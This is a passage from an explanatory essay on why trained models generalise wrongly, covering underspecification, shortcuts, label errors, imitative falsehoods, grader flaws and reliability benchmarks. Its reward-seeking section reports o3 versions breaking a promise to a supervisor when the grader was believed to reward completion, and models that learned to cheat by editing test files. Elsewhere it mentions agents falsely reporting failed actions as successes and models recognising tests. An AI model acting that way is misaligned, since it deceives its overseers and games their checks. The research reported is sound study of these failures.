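In SimpleLogic and the XOR model, the right rule fits the training distribution slightly better than the shortcut does. Sometimes the two fit equally well. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) gives the example of photographs in which birds appear in nature and cars appear in cities. A model can label them correctly from the shape of the object or from the background. If no training photograph shows a bird in a street, the data doesn't show whether the labels refer to the object or the background.

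This is underspecification, the condition in which many different learned rules fit the training and held-out data equally well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, illustrate it with a standard model of an epidemic. In the early stages, the number of infections grows at a rate of

β − 1/D,

where β is the rate of transmission and D is how long a person stays infectious. Early case counts reveal this difference but not the two separate values. For example, β = 0.3 per day with D = 10 days gives growth of 0.2 per day, and so does β = 0.7 with D = 2. Under the model's equations, about 30 percent of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and under 5 percent in the second.

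D'Amour and colleagues then looked for the same problem in large networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on the same data with the same method. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random parts of training. They tested the copies on ordinary ImageNet images, distorted versions of those images, and ObjectNet, a collection of photos of familiar objects in unusual settings.

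| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary images, but their accuracy on pixelated images varied more than twenty times as much. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images was also a poor predictor of its accuracy on distorted ones.

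The copies also differed on ordinary test images, which, unlike the distorted ones, are within the training distribution. On average, two copies gave different labels to 16.0 percent of these images, so at least one was wrong each time. The copies had the same training data and average accuracy, so chance in training determined which images each got wrong. In a similar experiment with ten models that classify skin conditions, accuracy varied more for one skin type than sampling noise would easily explain, although that type made up nearly a fifth of the test images. D'Amour and colleagues treat the skin-type result as exploratory.

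When a task is underspecified, the intended rule would score just as well as the shortcut, so a developer who finds a way to favour that rule may not lose any accuracy. In other cases, the shortcut gives better average accuracy than the intended rule, and further training on the same distribution only strengthens the shortcut.

### Sentence patterns in language models

Language models can learn shortcuts from grammar. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) report in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* that a model answered "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsense question with the same sequence of parts of speech. If that sequence mostly accompanied geography questions in training, it is a good clue to the kind of answer required.

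To test this, Shaib and colleagues fine-tuned three OLMo-2 models on 21,606 statements that linked pairs such as Paris and France. Each kind of relation, such as the country of a place or the genre of a work, had its own sentence pattern. The researchers then asked the models to complete the pairs using the usual pattern, the pattern of an unrelated subject area, or the usual pattern with key words replaced by their opposites:

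| OLMo-2 model | Usual pattern | Pattern from another subject | Usual pattern with opposite words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 93% | 42% | 90% |
| 7 billion parameters | 92% | 51% | 90% |
| 13 billion parameters | 94% | 40% | 93% |

The training data included all the pairs and all the patterns, but not these combinations of them. Accuracy roughly halved when the pattern changed, whereas reversing the meaning of key words made almost no difference. Replacing the words with random ones reduced accuracy to between 13 and 24 percent, so the models still used the words to some extent.

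The experiment's design makes the result look somewhat worse than it is. To avoid giving other clues, the researchers used vague sentences, such as one stating that two things share "an established relationship". That left the pattern as one of the few clues to which relation a sentence was about, so it was sensible for the models to learn to use it.

Shaib and colleagues also tested models without fine-tuning them. When classifying the sentiment of tweets with reworded instructions, OLMo-2-7B scored 85 percent on familiar patterns and 48 percent on others, and GPT-4o scored 69 and 36 percent. But they counted a pattern as familiar only if the model had answered correctly with the original wording. A reworded version of an instruction that already failed will often fail too, whatever the reason, so the method itself produces some of this gap. Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o results speculative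 because they can't confirm what it was trained on, and they didn't test reasoning models. The fine-tuning experiment is good evidence that language models can learn this shortcut, but it is still unclear how much the shortcut affects current chatbots.

### Does a shortcut matter if the inputs stay the same?

A shortcut that is right on 99.9 percent of the training distribution will be right on about 99.9 percent of new inputs from that distribution, so it may seem harmless as long as inputs of each kind appear as often as they did in training.

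This is correct as a claim about averages. Someone who sorts many messages, and for whom all mistakes are equally bad, loses almost nothing by using the shortcut. Zhang and colleagues accept that learning statistical patterns is a major goal in most language tasks. For example, the word "happy" in a review is good evidence that the reviewer liked the product. Their rules-first BERT would also work well for someone whose puzzles all came from the rules-first generator.

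The argument fails when the exceptions are the cases that matter most. D'Amour and colleagues describe a model for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around lesions that doctors judged to be cancerous. Suppose such a model is given 10,000 lesions, with each kind of input as frequent as it was in training, and 1,000 of them are cancerous. Doctors have marked 990 of the cancers, missed ten, and marked none of the harmless lesions. The rule "marked means cancerous" is then right 99.9 percent of the time, but its ten errors are the ten cancers the doctors missed, so the model adds nothing to what they already knew.

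A shortcut also concentrates a model's errors in particular groups of inputs. By the e/p calculation, a model with an average error of 0.1 percent can be wrong on every input in a group that makes up 0.1 percent of the total, and LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem describes a network that comes close to this. If that group is patients with unmarked cancers, every one of them gets a wrong answer despite the low average error.

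A developer also cannot count on the frequencies staying the same, because deploying a model can change them. For example, a diagnostic model might examine lesions before any doctor has marked them. The rule "marked means cancerous" would then classify all 10,000 lesions as harmless and miss the 1,000 cancers among them.

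## What if the training signal itself is wrong?

In SimpleLogic and the XOR model, every training answer was correct, so a model that fitted the data perfectly would also have been right. Real training answers come from people, existing text or automatic graders, and some of them are wrong.

In the example of the 10,000 skin lesions, the rule "marked means cancerous" was wrong only about the ten cancers that doctors had missed. If the developer saved money by using the doctors' judgements as labels instead of biopsies, those ten cancers would be labelled "harmless", and the rule would match every label. A better model that detects all 1,000 cancers would differ from ten labels and score 99.9 percent. Both training and held-out testing would favour the worse model.

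An output can therefore be right by three standards: it can match the training target (here, the doctor's judgement), match what the developer intended, or be true. The last two usually agree, but if a lease misstates the size of a flat, a good summary repeats the lease's figure.

Training-data coverage directly helps a model only to match its training targets. The guarantees of learning theory have the same limit, because both the measured and the "true" error in Hoeffding's inequality are rates of disagreement with the labels. If the labels are consistently wrong about some kind of input, more data and a better model make the outputs repeat that error more consistently.

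### Random and systematic label errors

Suppose a careless annotator flips each label in a yes-or-no task with probability η, whatever the input. A model with a real error rate of e then disagrees with the labels at a rate of

e(1 − η) + (1 − e)η = η + (1 − 2η)e.

If η is 10 percent, a perfect model appears to be wrong 10 percent of the time, and a model that is wrong 5 percent of the time appears to be wrong 14 percent of the time. Both measured error rates are too high, but the better model still has the lower one as long as η is below 50 percent. A developer who knows η can also solve for e.

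Random errors tend to cancel out in training as well. Suppose a model gives each kind of input the label that most of its training examples have. The table compares an annotator who makes random errors 10 percent of the time with one who always mislabels this kind of input:

| Training examples of this kind | Chance of learning the wrong answer, random errors | Chance of learning the wrong answer, systematic error |
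|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 100% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 100% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 100% |

Random errors therefore do most of their harm on rare cases, where the model has only one or two examples to learn from. Systematic errors do as much harm on common inputs as on rare ones, and they are harder to notice. If 10 percent of labels are flipped at random, no model can be expected to score above 90 percent on held-out data, which may prompt someone to check the labels. But a model that reproduces a systematic error can score 100 percent if the held-out labels contain the same error.

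People can disagree with even a careful answer key. For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception, and had two outside researchers test the key. One chose the true answer from a pair for each of 100 questions and disagreed with the key on 7 percent. The other answered 250 questions with internet access, and 6 percent of those answers were false according to the key. Lin and colleagues suspect that some of these disagreements were the outside researchers' mistakes, so the key's error rate is probably lower. The second researcher's score of 94 percent became the benchmark's human baseline. Once models score that high, differences between them may partly reflect errors in the key.

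### Falsehoods learned by imitation

In pre-training, the target is whatever token comes next in the text, whether or not the text is true. Suppose 60 percent of the texts that answer a question repeat a myth and 40 percent correct it. A model that has learned this distribution perfectly gives the myth a 60 percent probability. If it always chooses the more probable answer, it repeats the myth every time.

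Lin and colleagues call a false answer an imitative falsehood if it has a high likelihood on the training distribution. They contrast this with ordinary failures to learn, such as GPT-3 answering 14,812 when the correct product of 1241 × 123 is 152,643. Learning the distribution better should make such errors less common but imitative falsehoods more common. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 answered only that you smash a mirror, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck.

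The best model tested on TruthfulQA, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, answered 58 percent of the questions truthfully. In several model families, larger models were generally less truthful. The largest GPT-Neo/J model, for example, was 17 percent less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. Larger models did better on control questions that had the same form but didn't involve a common misconception.

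Lin and colleagues tested candidate questions on the largest GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently got right, which produced 437 of the 817 questions. The 58 percent is therefore not an estimate of GPT-3's accuracy on ordinary questions. The filter may also exaggerate the decline with model size within the GPT-3 family, though it explains the same trend in other families less convincingly.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes similar "inverse scaling" in a task about whether a bet was worth taking. The prompt included worked examples that were correctly labelled but misleading. Accuracy started at about chance and fell below it once training used more than about 10^22 arithmetic operations. The survey suggests that this can happen when a wrong answer is the more probable text, because larger models then produce it more consistently.

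Lin and colleagues thought fine-tuning models with objectives other than imitating web text was more promising than making them larger. Post-training does this, and newer models do much better on the benchmark. In 2025 the benchmark's creators released a version that pairs each true answer with one false answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model tested, was probably close to human performance, according to *New, Improved Multiple-Choice TruthfulQA*.

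That result is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six surface features of the answers, such as length and the number of negative words. Without seeing the questions, it separated true answers from false ones with 68.9 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that a denial is often the right response to a question about a myth, but a model could still gain many points just by preferring denials.

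Tests in which models write their own answers suggest that the problem persists. *MedRedFlag* (2026) used health questions that contain a false assumption. GPT-5 addressed the assumption in 88 percent of its responses and accommodated it in 73 percent, so at least 61 percent corrected the assumption but still gave advice that went along with it.

*When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-4, now an old model, had an error rate of 41.6 percent on myths about autism, worse than the human average. However, the models tested did better than people on technical myths and on those widely debunked in the scientific literature, such as the claim that screen use causes autism. This pattern fits the idea that the balance of true and false statements in the training text matters, not just the amount of text on the subject.

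Newer chatbots can also search the web, which gives them another source to imitate. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), six chatbots with web access answered 30 questions based on recent false narratives from Russia, China and Iran. They debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time on average. A few months earlier, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims about the news more than 28 percent of the time.

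Most of these claims were too recent to be in the training data, so the tests show more about how chatbots handle search results than about which myths they absorbed in training. But errors from training may have a similar cause. NPR cites a working paper by Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, which found more inaccurate answers on subjects with many questionable sources and few reliable ones. Wack and other researchers also found that adding fact-checking articles to a model's training data may greatly improve its answers. More data on a subject can therefore help a great deal if it includes the corrections.

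### Graders that reward what looks right

Reinforcement learning trains a model to satisfy a grader rather than to predict the next token, but graders can be wrong too. Some reward guessing over admitting ignorance, and a grader that runs automatic tests on a program will accept any program that passes them, even if it isn't what the user asked for.

Suppose the grader rewards the answer the developer wants on 980 of 1,000 training tasks and a convincing wrong answer on the other 20. A model that does what the developer wants earns 980 rewards, while one that gives whatever answer the grader will reward earns all 1,000. The wrong rule therefore has the advantage, whereas in SimpleLogic the right rule had a slight advantage over the shortcut. If the grader is right on all 1,000 tasks, the two models earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor either.

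These models are hard to tell apart because they behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, addressed this by changing what a model believed about its grader. They generated thousands of fictional news articles, memos and papers about the preferences of the grader and of another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership. They trained one copy of the model on documents in which, for example, the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and users prefer double ones. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The documents described only what each party wanted, so the model had no examples of AI behaviour to imitate.

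If R is the share of programs that use single quotation marks, the measure is

R(grader wants single, users want double) − R(grader wants double, users want single).

A positive result means the model's outputs favor the grader over the opposing party. The researchers included an opposing party because, in early trials with only one party, models inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing. For most comparisons, they converted the rates to log-odds, ln(R/(1 − R)), because a rate already near 0 or 100 percent has little room to move.

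They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, taken from different points in one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more strongly with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law alike. When the documents set two of those three against each other, the results changed comparatively little over the run, so the later versions weren't simply following all the documents more closely. The rise was clear on short programming problems but mixed on longer, more realistic ones.

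In another test, about honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. This time the documents put the grader and OpenAI's leadership on opposite sides, one for completing the task at any cost and the other for honesty.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise, grader rewards completion | Broke its promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference |
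|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before it trained on any documents, so the documents didn't create the dishonesty. The belief that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour, even though the same documents described leadership as wanting the task done. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern.

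Højmark and colleagues also studied models that Redwood Research, a safety organization, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the test files. For gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the one that learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

These experiments are good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to aim at its grader's approval, but poor evidence of how often released models do so. The o3 results come from a single training run, most of the tasks were short, and the versions tested had not received the safety training that normally follows. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in ways nobody checked for.

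### Does distribution shift explain most safety failures?

In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Benjamin Plaut argues that many safety failures result from distribution shift, a difference between the situations in training and those in use. His argument, simplified, is that developers presumably wouldn't deploy a system that had behaved badly in training, so if a deployed system behaves badly, something about its situation has probably changed. One of his examples is a set of networks that learned to detect pneumonia from one hospital's X-rays and did worse on X-rays from other hospitals.

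Plaut lists several exceptions. Developers may have missed a problem that existed in training because it was rare or their testing was inadequate, or they may have noticed it and judged it acceptable. Harm can also come from interactions between systems, even if each is safe by itself. Privacy problems also seem largely unrelated to shift.

Other alignment researchers think a misbehaving model has usually either behaved the same way in training without anyone recognizing it as bad, or met a situation unlike those it trained on. Wrong labels and imitated myths belong in the first category. The mirror question, for example, is an ordinary one, and the superstitious answer accurately imitates the training text.

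Part of this dispute is about definitions. Critics of the emphasis on distribution shift point out that the real world is always changing, so almost any failure will follow some change. If a situation counts as new just because the model hadn't caused a catastrophe in it before, every catastrophe involves a shift by definition.

The distinction matters more for choosing a remedy. Plaut wants systems to detect unfamiliar situations and ask for help. This could catch an X-ray from an unfamiliar hospital, but it wouldn't help with a familiar question if the model has learned the wrong answer well. Plaut's starting assumption is also weakest where outputs are hard to check, since developers can't withhold a model for bad behaviour that looks good to them.

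Models that seek their grader's approval fit both descriptions. The grader may have rewarded bad behaviour in training without anyone noticing, and the worst consequences may come later, when no grader is present. Plaut considers this move from supervised to unsupervised work a critical kind of shift.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates the two problems more clearly in a series of essays on how to solve alignment. Carlsmith distinguishes "safe inputs", on which developers can test an AI without risking disaster, from "dangerous inputs", on which it would have a real chance of escaping human control. For Carlsmith, the most fundamental difficulty is that good behaviour has to extend from safe inputs to dangerous ones, and developers can't test this directly or try again after a catastrophic failure.

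Developers may fail to get good behaviour even on inputs that are safe to test, because they can't always judge it. The AI's actions may be too complicated to follow, or nobody may know how to tell whether it is being honest. If developers unknowingly reward lying or cheating, they may give the AI motives that lead to worse behaviour on dangerous inputs. Carlsmith thinks the size of this effect is an open question, since an AI that sometimes cheats on its tasks won't necessarily try to take over the world.

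### What broadening the training set can fix

A common proposal is to train models on a wider range of situations. This should work in cases like CoinRun, a simple video game that Plaut discusses. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to collect it about 95 percent of the time. When researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. If the coin had been in random places during training, running to the wall would have been a losing strategy.

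For language models, the alignment version of this proposal adds training on decisions such as whether to evade human control, set in many contexts. Developers would then rely less on the hope that good behaviour in ordinary chats extends to such decisions. This only partly addresses whether good behaviour extends to new inputs, because a simulated opportunity to seize power may differ from a real one. Plaut expects more diverse training to help but thinks it can't cover everything a general system will meet, partly because the world keeps changing.

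Broadening the training data doesn't correct wrong judgements about how the model should behave. Each added example needs a target, and a grader that mistakes convincing answers for correct ones will make the same mistake on the new examples.

Højmark and colleagues argue that broadening may fail against reward-seeking even when the grader is accurate. The wall-seeking agent loses its reward when the coin is moved, but a model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward earns full reward on the new examples too. Models may also recognize an artificial scenario as a test. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-5.5 decided that a conflict between user and grader preferences was a test and wrote the code in the users' preferred style. A model could likewise behave well on the added scenarios because it recognizes them as tests.

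To find out whether the targets are wrong, a developer has to compare some of them with a better source. For the skin lesions, that means biopsying some of the 9,010 that doctors left unmarked. Only ten of these are cancerous, so the developer would need to test about 2,300 at random to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

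## How reliable are current models on easy, familiar tasks?

Two models could both be right 97 percent of the time on easy questions, even if one fails at random and the other always fails on the same questions. Their average accuracy would be identical, but asking each question several times would reveal the difference.

Researchers use two measures to compare such models. For a given question, pass^k is the chance that all k attempts are right, and pass@k is the chance that at least one is. If attempts are independent and each has a probability p of being right, then

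pass^k = p^k and pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model's score is the average over all the questions. For these two models, this gives:

| Measure | 3% chance of error on every question | Always wrong on the same 3% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 97% | 97% |
| pass^4 | 88.5% | 97% |
| pass^20 | 54.4% | 97% |
| pass@4 | over 99.999% | 97% |

The high pass@4 of the model that fails at random is useful only if someone can recognize a right answer.

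### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) applied these measures to 18 recent models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The benchmark, which Google DeepMind published in November, has 544 prompts that most people can answer without special knowledge. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. In another, it has to list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

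The researchers started from failures that people had shared on social media, then wrote new prompts that each tested one simple skill. They kept a prompt only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts and such a failure would strike people as absurd. They then wrote variants with the same logic and difficulty but different details, such as names, order or layout, and again kept only those that some model had failed. Four people tried each original prompt without tools, and the researchers dropped any that more than one person got wrong. After a further check for ambiguous prompts and wrong answer keys, 136 families of four prompts remained.

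Each model answered every prompt six times. The strictest score, family pass^4, is the chance that a model answers all four prompts in a family correctly four times each, which means 16 correct answers out of 16.

| Model | Single attempt | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
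| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The top five models are right on 96 to 98 percent of single attempts, but on average they get 85.8 percent of whole families right. If every attempt had an independent 3 percent chance of error, that figure would be about 61 percent, so these models' errors must be concentrated on certain prompts.

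The clearest example is GPT-6.2 Astra, which gets nearly all of its failed prompts wrong on every attempt. Its score therefore rises by only 0.1 points when it has four attempts instead of one. Its pass^4 is 97.5 percent, but would be 91.5 percent if its errors were spread evenly across prompts. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is much more erratic and gains 15 points from the extra attempts. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall on whole families comes from prompts that a model never got right, and the other half comes from variation between runs.

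Kelly and colleagues found that the top 12 models got at least one right answer in 99.3 to 100 percent of families, and they conclude that the leading models rarely fail for lack of capability. That conclusion seems too generous to me, because a model passes this test if any one of its 16 answers to four different prompts is right. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100 percent even though it almost never solves about 2 percent of the prompts. Its score shows only that it can do some tasks of each kind.

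A model can also fail a prompt even when it reliably answers close variants of it. Among the top 12 models, in 61 to 85 percent of the four-prompt families where a model failed at all, it failed on only one prompt and answered the other three correctly on all six attempts. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The models gave 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts at that variant, compared with 11 in 324 attempts at the other three. The researchers had checked that all four variants had the same logic and a clear answer, so the reason this one was harder was not obvious to the people who wrote it.

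### Visual errors

Most of the remaining errors are in visual perception. An AI judge put 73 percent of wrong answers in this category, and a second judge put 72 percent there. The models mostly misjudged positions and directions or miscounted objects. The top nine models scored 83 to 97 percent on text-only families and 64 to 89 percent on those with images.

Extra reasoning helps much less with images than with text. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its family pass^4 from 55.1 to 97.5 percent on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 66.8 to 69.9 percent on vision tasks. Gemini 4 Hydrogen did worse on vision tasks with more reasoning. A plausible explanation is that reasoning can correct a mistake in a procedure but can't supply a detail the model missed in the image.

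Across all the candidate prompts, people did best on vision and worst on mathematical and symbolic tasks, the reverse of the order for models. On the original prompts in the final benchmark, individual people were right 90.8 percent of the time, even though the researchers had removed the prompts people found hardest. Nobody tested whether one person could get a whole family of prompts right four times, so the results don't show that models are less reliable than people on these tasks.

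### What the benchmark leaves open

The scores can't be used as error rates for easy questions in general, because the researchers kept only prompts that some model had failed. This filter strongly favored prompts that models often get wrong. If attempts are independent, a prompt models get wrong once in a thousand attempts has about a 2 percent chance of producing a failure in 20 attempts, while one they get wrong once in ten has about an 88 percent chance. Most of the 18 models came out after the researchers collected the prompts, but they may well share weaknesses with the older models used for filtering. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, point out that running more attempts can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

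It is also unclear how familiar the prompts are, because the models' training data are not public. The data very probably included many examples of counting objects and reading signs, since both are everyday activities. But listing the colours of the third letters in a neon sign may be a rare case or a new combination of familiar skills, and the benchmark can't separate failures on such tasks from failures on thoroughly covered inputs.

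Familiarity seems to cause some of the errors. In 8 percent of wrong answers, the model solved a well-known puzzle instead of the altered version in the prompt, or accepted a false premise.

### Coverage of good responses

*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses "coverage" in another sense, to mean that a model assigns enough probability to good responses. Such coverage explains how a model can be very useful even when most of its individual outputs are wrong.

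Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of proving some theorem correctly on each attempt. The chance of getting at least one correct proof is 90 percent with 22 attempts and 99 percent with 44. If a proof checker can pick out a correct one, the user nearly always gets it, a method researchers call Best-of-N sampling. Each attempt is still wrong 90 percent of the time, and the chance that four in a row are correct is 0.01 percent.

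Chen and colleagues define a coverage profile, Cov_N, as the share of responses drawn from the training distribution whose probability under the model is at most 1/N of their probability under that distribution. They prove that Best-of-N succeeds with roughly N attempts if and only if Cov_N is low.

The result assumes that the training distribution includes good responses. If only 10 percent of its responses are correct, the guarantee requires about ten times as many attempts, and the bound on the failure rate is ten times as high, because the responses the model fails to cover could all be correct.

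According to the paper's main theorem, next-token prediction can achieve good coverage with less data than it needs for a low loss. For example, if a coin has a 0.1 percent chance of landing heads, a training set of 500 flips will be all tails about 61 percent of the time. A model that copies those frequencies gives heads a probability of zero. Its expected loss is infinite because heads can still occur, but its coverage is excellent on average because it misses only 0.1 percent of outcomes. Even so, it will never produce heads, however many times it is sampled.

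Reinforcement learning rewards good responses that the model already produces some of the time, so Chen and colleagues say it probably needs some form of coverage too. Good coverage allows sampling and further training to succeed, but it doesn't guarantee that the next output will be right.

### Agents over repeated runs

An agent is a model that carries out a task by using tools, such as a booking system. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 507 simulated business tasks, such as refunding part of an order or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. An attempt succeeded only if it left the company's records in the right state, with no unwanted changes.

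Claude Opus 5 completed 66.5 percent of tasks on a single attempt, and Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, completed 57.4 percent. When all 20 attempts had to succeed, the figures fell to 47.5 and 17.6 percent, widening the gap from 9 points to 30. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B completed 89.4 percent of tasks at least once in 20 attempts, but only 10.9 percent in all 20.

Retrying is also riskier for an agent than for a chatbot, because an agent's failed attempt can do damage. On average, 10.3 percent of failures involved an action that went through but left the records wrong, and agents sometimes reported these actions as successful.

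Average success was 58.8 percent on retail tasks and 33.2 percent on car insurance tasks. Li and colleagues suggest that models may be more familiar with standard shopping procedures. That explanation fits the idea that coverage raises average performance, but they couldn't check it because they had no access to the training data.

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task in two agent benchmarks, and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy over 24 months of releases. Their score for consistent outcomes on a task is

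(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of successful runs. It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Smaller models often scored as high as larger ones or higher. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task, though the formula also gives full marks for consistent failure.

Consistency on short questions may have improved since then. GPT-5.5, one of the newest models in that study, scored 84.5 percent on single attempts in Humanity's First Exam and 79.2 percent on pass^4. That gap is much wider than GPT-6.2 Astra's, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-5.5 because Kelly and colleagues used that model to select the prompts.

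### How errors compound

Small error rates matter more in long tasks. If a task has N steps, each is right with probability p, and any error ruins the result, the chance of success is p^N. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the number of steps at which the chance of success falls to s:

N = ln(s) / ln(p).

| Accuracy per step | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps | Steps at which success falls below 50% |
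|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 73.7% | 4.8% | 23 |
| 99% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 6,932 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent would hardly change the score on a test of single steps, but it lets a model complete tasks ten times as long. Checking has the same effect. If an agent makes an error on 1 percent of steps but catches and fixes nine out of ten errors, only 0.1 percent of steps stay wrong.

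*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats this formula as a useful baseline, not an established law. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds that if errors depend on one another, the actual chance of success can be well above or below p^N.

Sinha and colleagues found that a model's earlier errors can lead it to make more. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of having made no mistakes. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the earlier conversation, the models made more new mistakes. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it. In another version of the task, GPT-5 could carry out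 over 2,100 steps in a single turn.

It is harder to tell how errors build up in realistic work. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human. An agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks would then succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 20 minutes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) had found a larger difference. The tasks that agents completed 80 percent of the time were four to six times shorter than those they completed half the time. Ord has since concluded that the failure rate probably falls as a task goes on.

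*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that success rates at different task lengths can't establish that an agent's failure rate falls during a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. Suppose an agent fails on 0.1 percent of steps in half of its tasks and on 10 percent of steps in the other half. It completes 67 percent of ten-step tasks and 55 percent of twenty-step tasks. Its chance of success therefore seems to rise from 67 percent on the first ten steps to 82 percent on the second ten. The failure rate is constant within each task, and the apparent improvement arises because the runs that reach the second ten steps are mostly on easy tasks.

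Repeated runs provide some evidence of such a mixture. Zhao cites an analysis of data from METR, the group that measured the task lengths. It found that all of an agent's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83 percent of cases, compared with the roughly 60 percent expected if runs were independent.

Zhao also tested two open reasoning models on tasks whose steps a program could check. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the same opening steps, partly because the longer tasks had longer lists in their prompts. An agent can therefore be less accurate on a step in a long task than on the same step in a short one, even before it makes an error.

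## How is coverage measured, and what does the score predict?

The training data for the models in Humanity's First Exam are private, but developers with access to a model's training data can measure coverage directly. The standard score for combination coverage, called combinatorial coverage, comes from software testing.

The developer lists the features that seem to matter and divides any continuous feature, such as brightness, into a few ranges. A t-way combination is a particular set of values for t of these features. For example, "rain at night" is a two-way combination of weather and time of day. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define the t-way coverage of a dataset D as

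CCₜ(D) = |Dₜ| / |Uₜ|,

where |Dₜ| is the number of different t-way combinations in the dataset and |Uₜ| is the number that are possible.

Suppose the training data for a driving system consist of three photographs:

| Photograph | Weather | Time | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear | Day | City |
| 2 | Clear | Night | Motorway |
| 3 | Rain | Day | Motorway |

All six values occur, so one-way coverage is 100 percent. Each photograph contains three pairs and no pair occurs twice, so the data include nine of the 12 possible pairs, and two-way coverage is 75 percent. The missing pairs are rain at night, rain in the city and night in the city. One photograph of a city on a rainy night would add all three and bring two-way coverage to 100 percent, but four of the eight full combinations would still be missing.

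The score ignores how often a combination occurs. A million more copies of the first photograph would leave two-way coverage at 75 percent.

### Comparing two datasets

Set-difference coverage compares one dataset with another instead of with everything possible:

SDCCₜ(A, B) = |Aₜ \ Bₜ| / |Aₜ|.

The top line counts the combinations that occur in A but not in B. Despite the name, a higher score means less overlap.

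Suppose the developer tests the driving system on two new photographs of a motorway, one taken on a clear day and one on a rainy night. Together they contain six pairs, of which only "rain at night" is missing from the training data. SDCC₂(test, training), the share of test pairs that are new to the model, is therefore 1/6, or 17 percent. In the other direction, SDCC₂(training, test) is the share of training pairs that are missing from the test, which is 4/9, or 44 percent.

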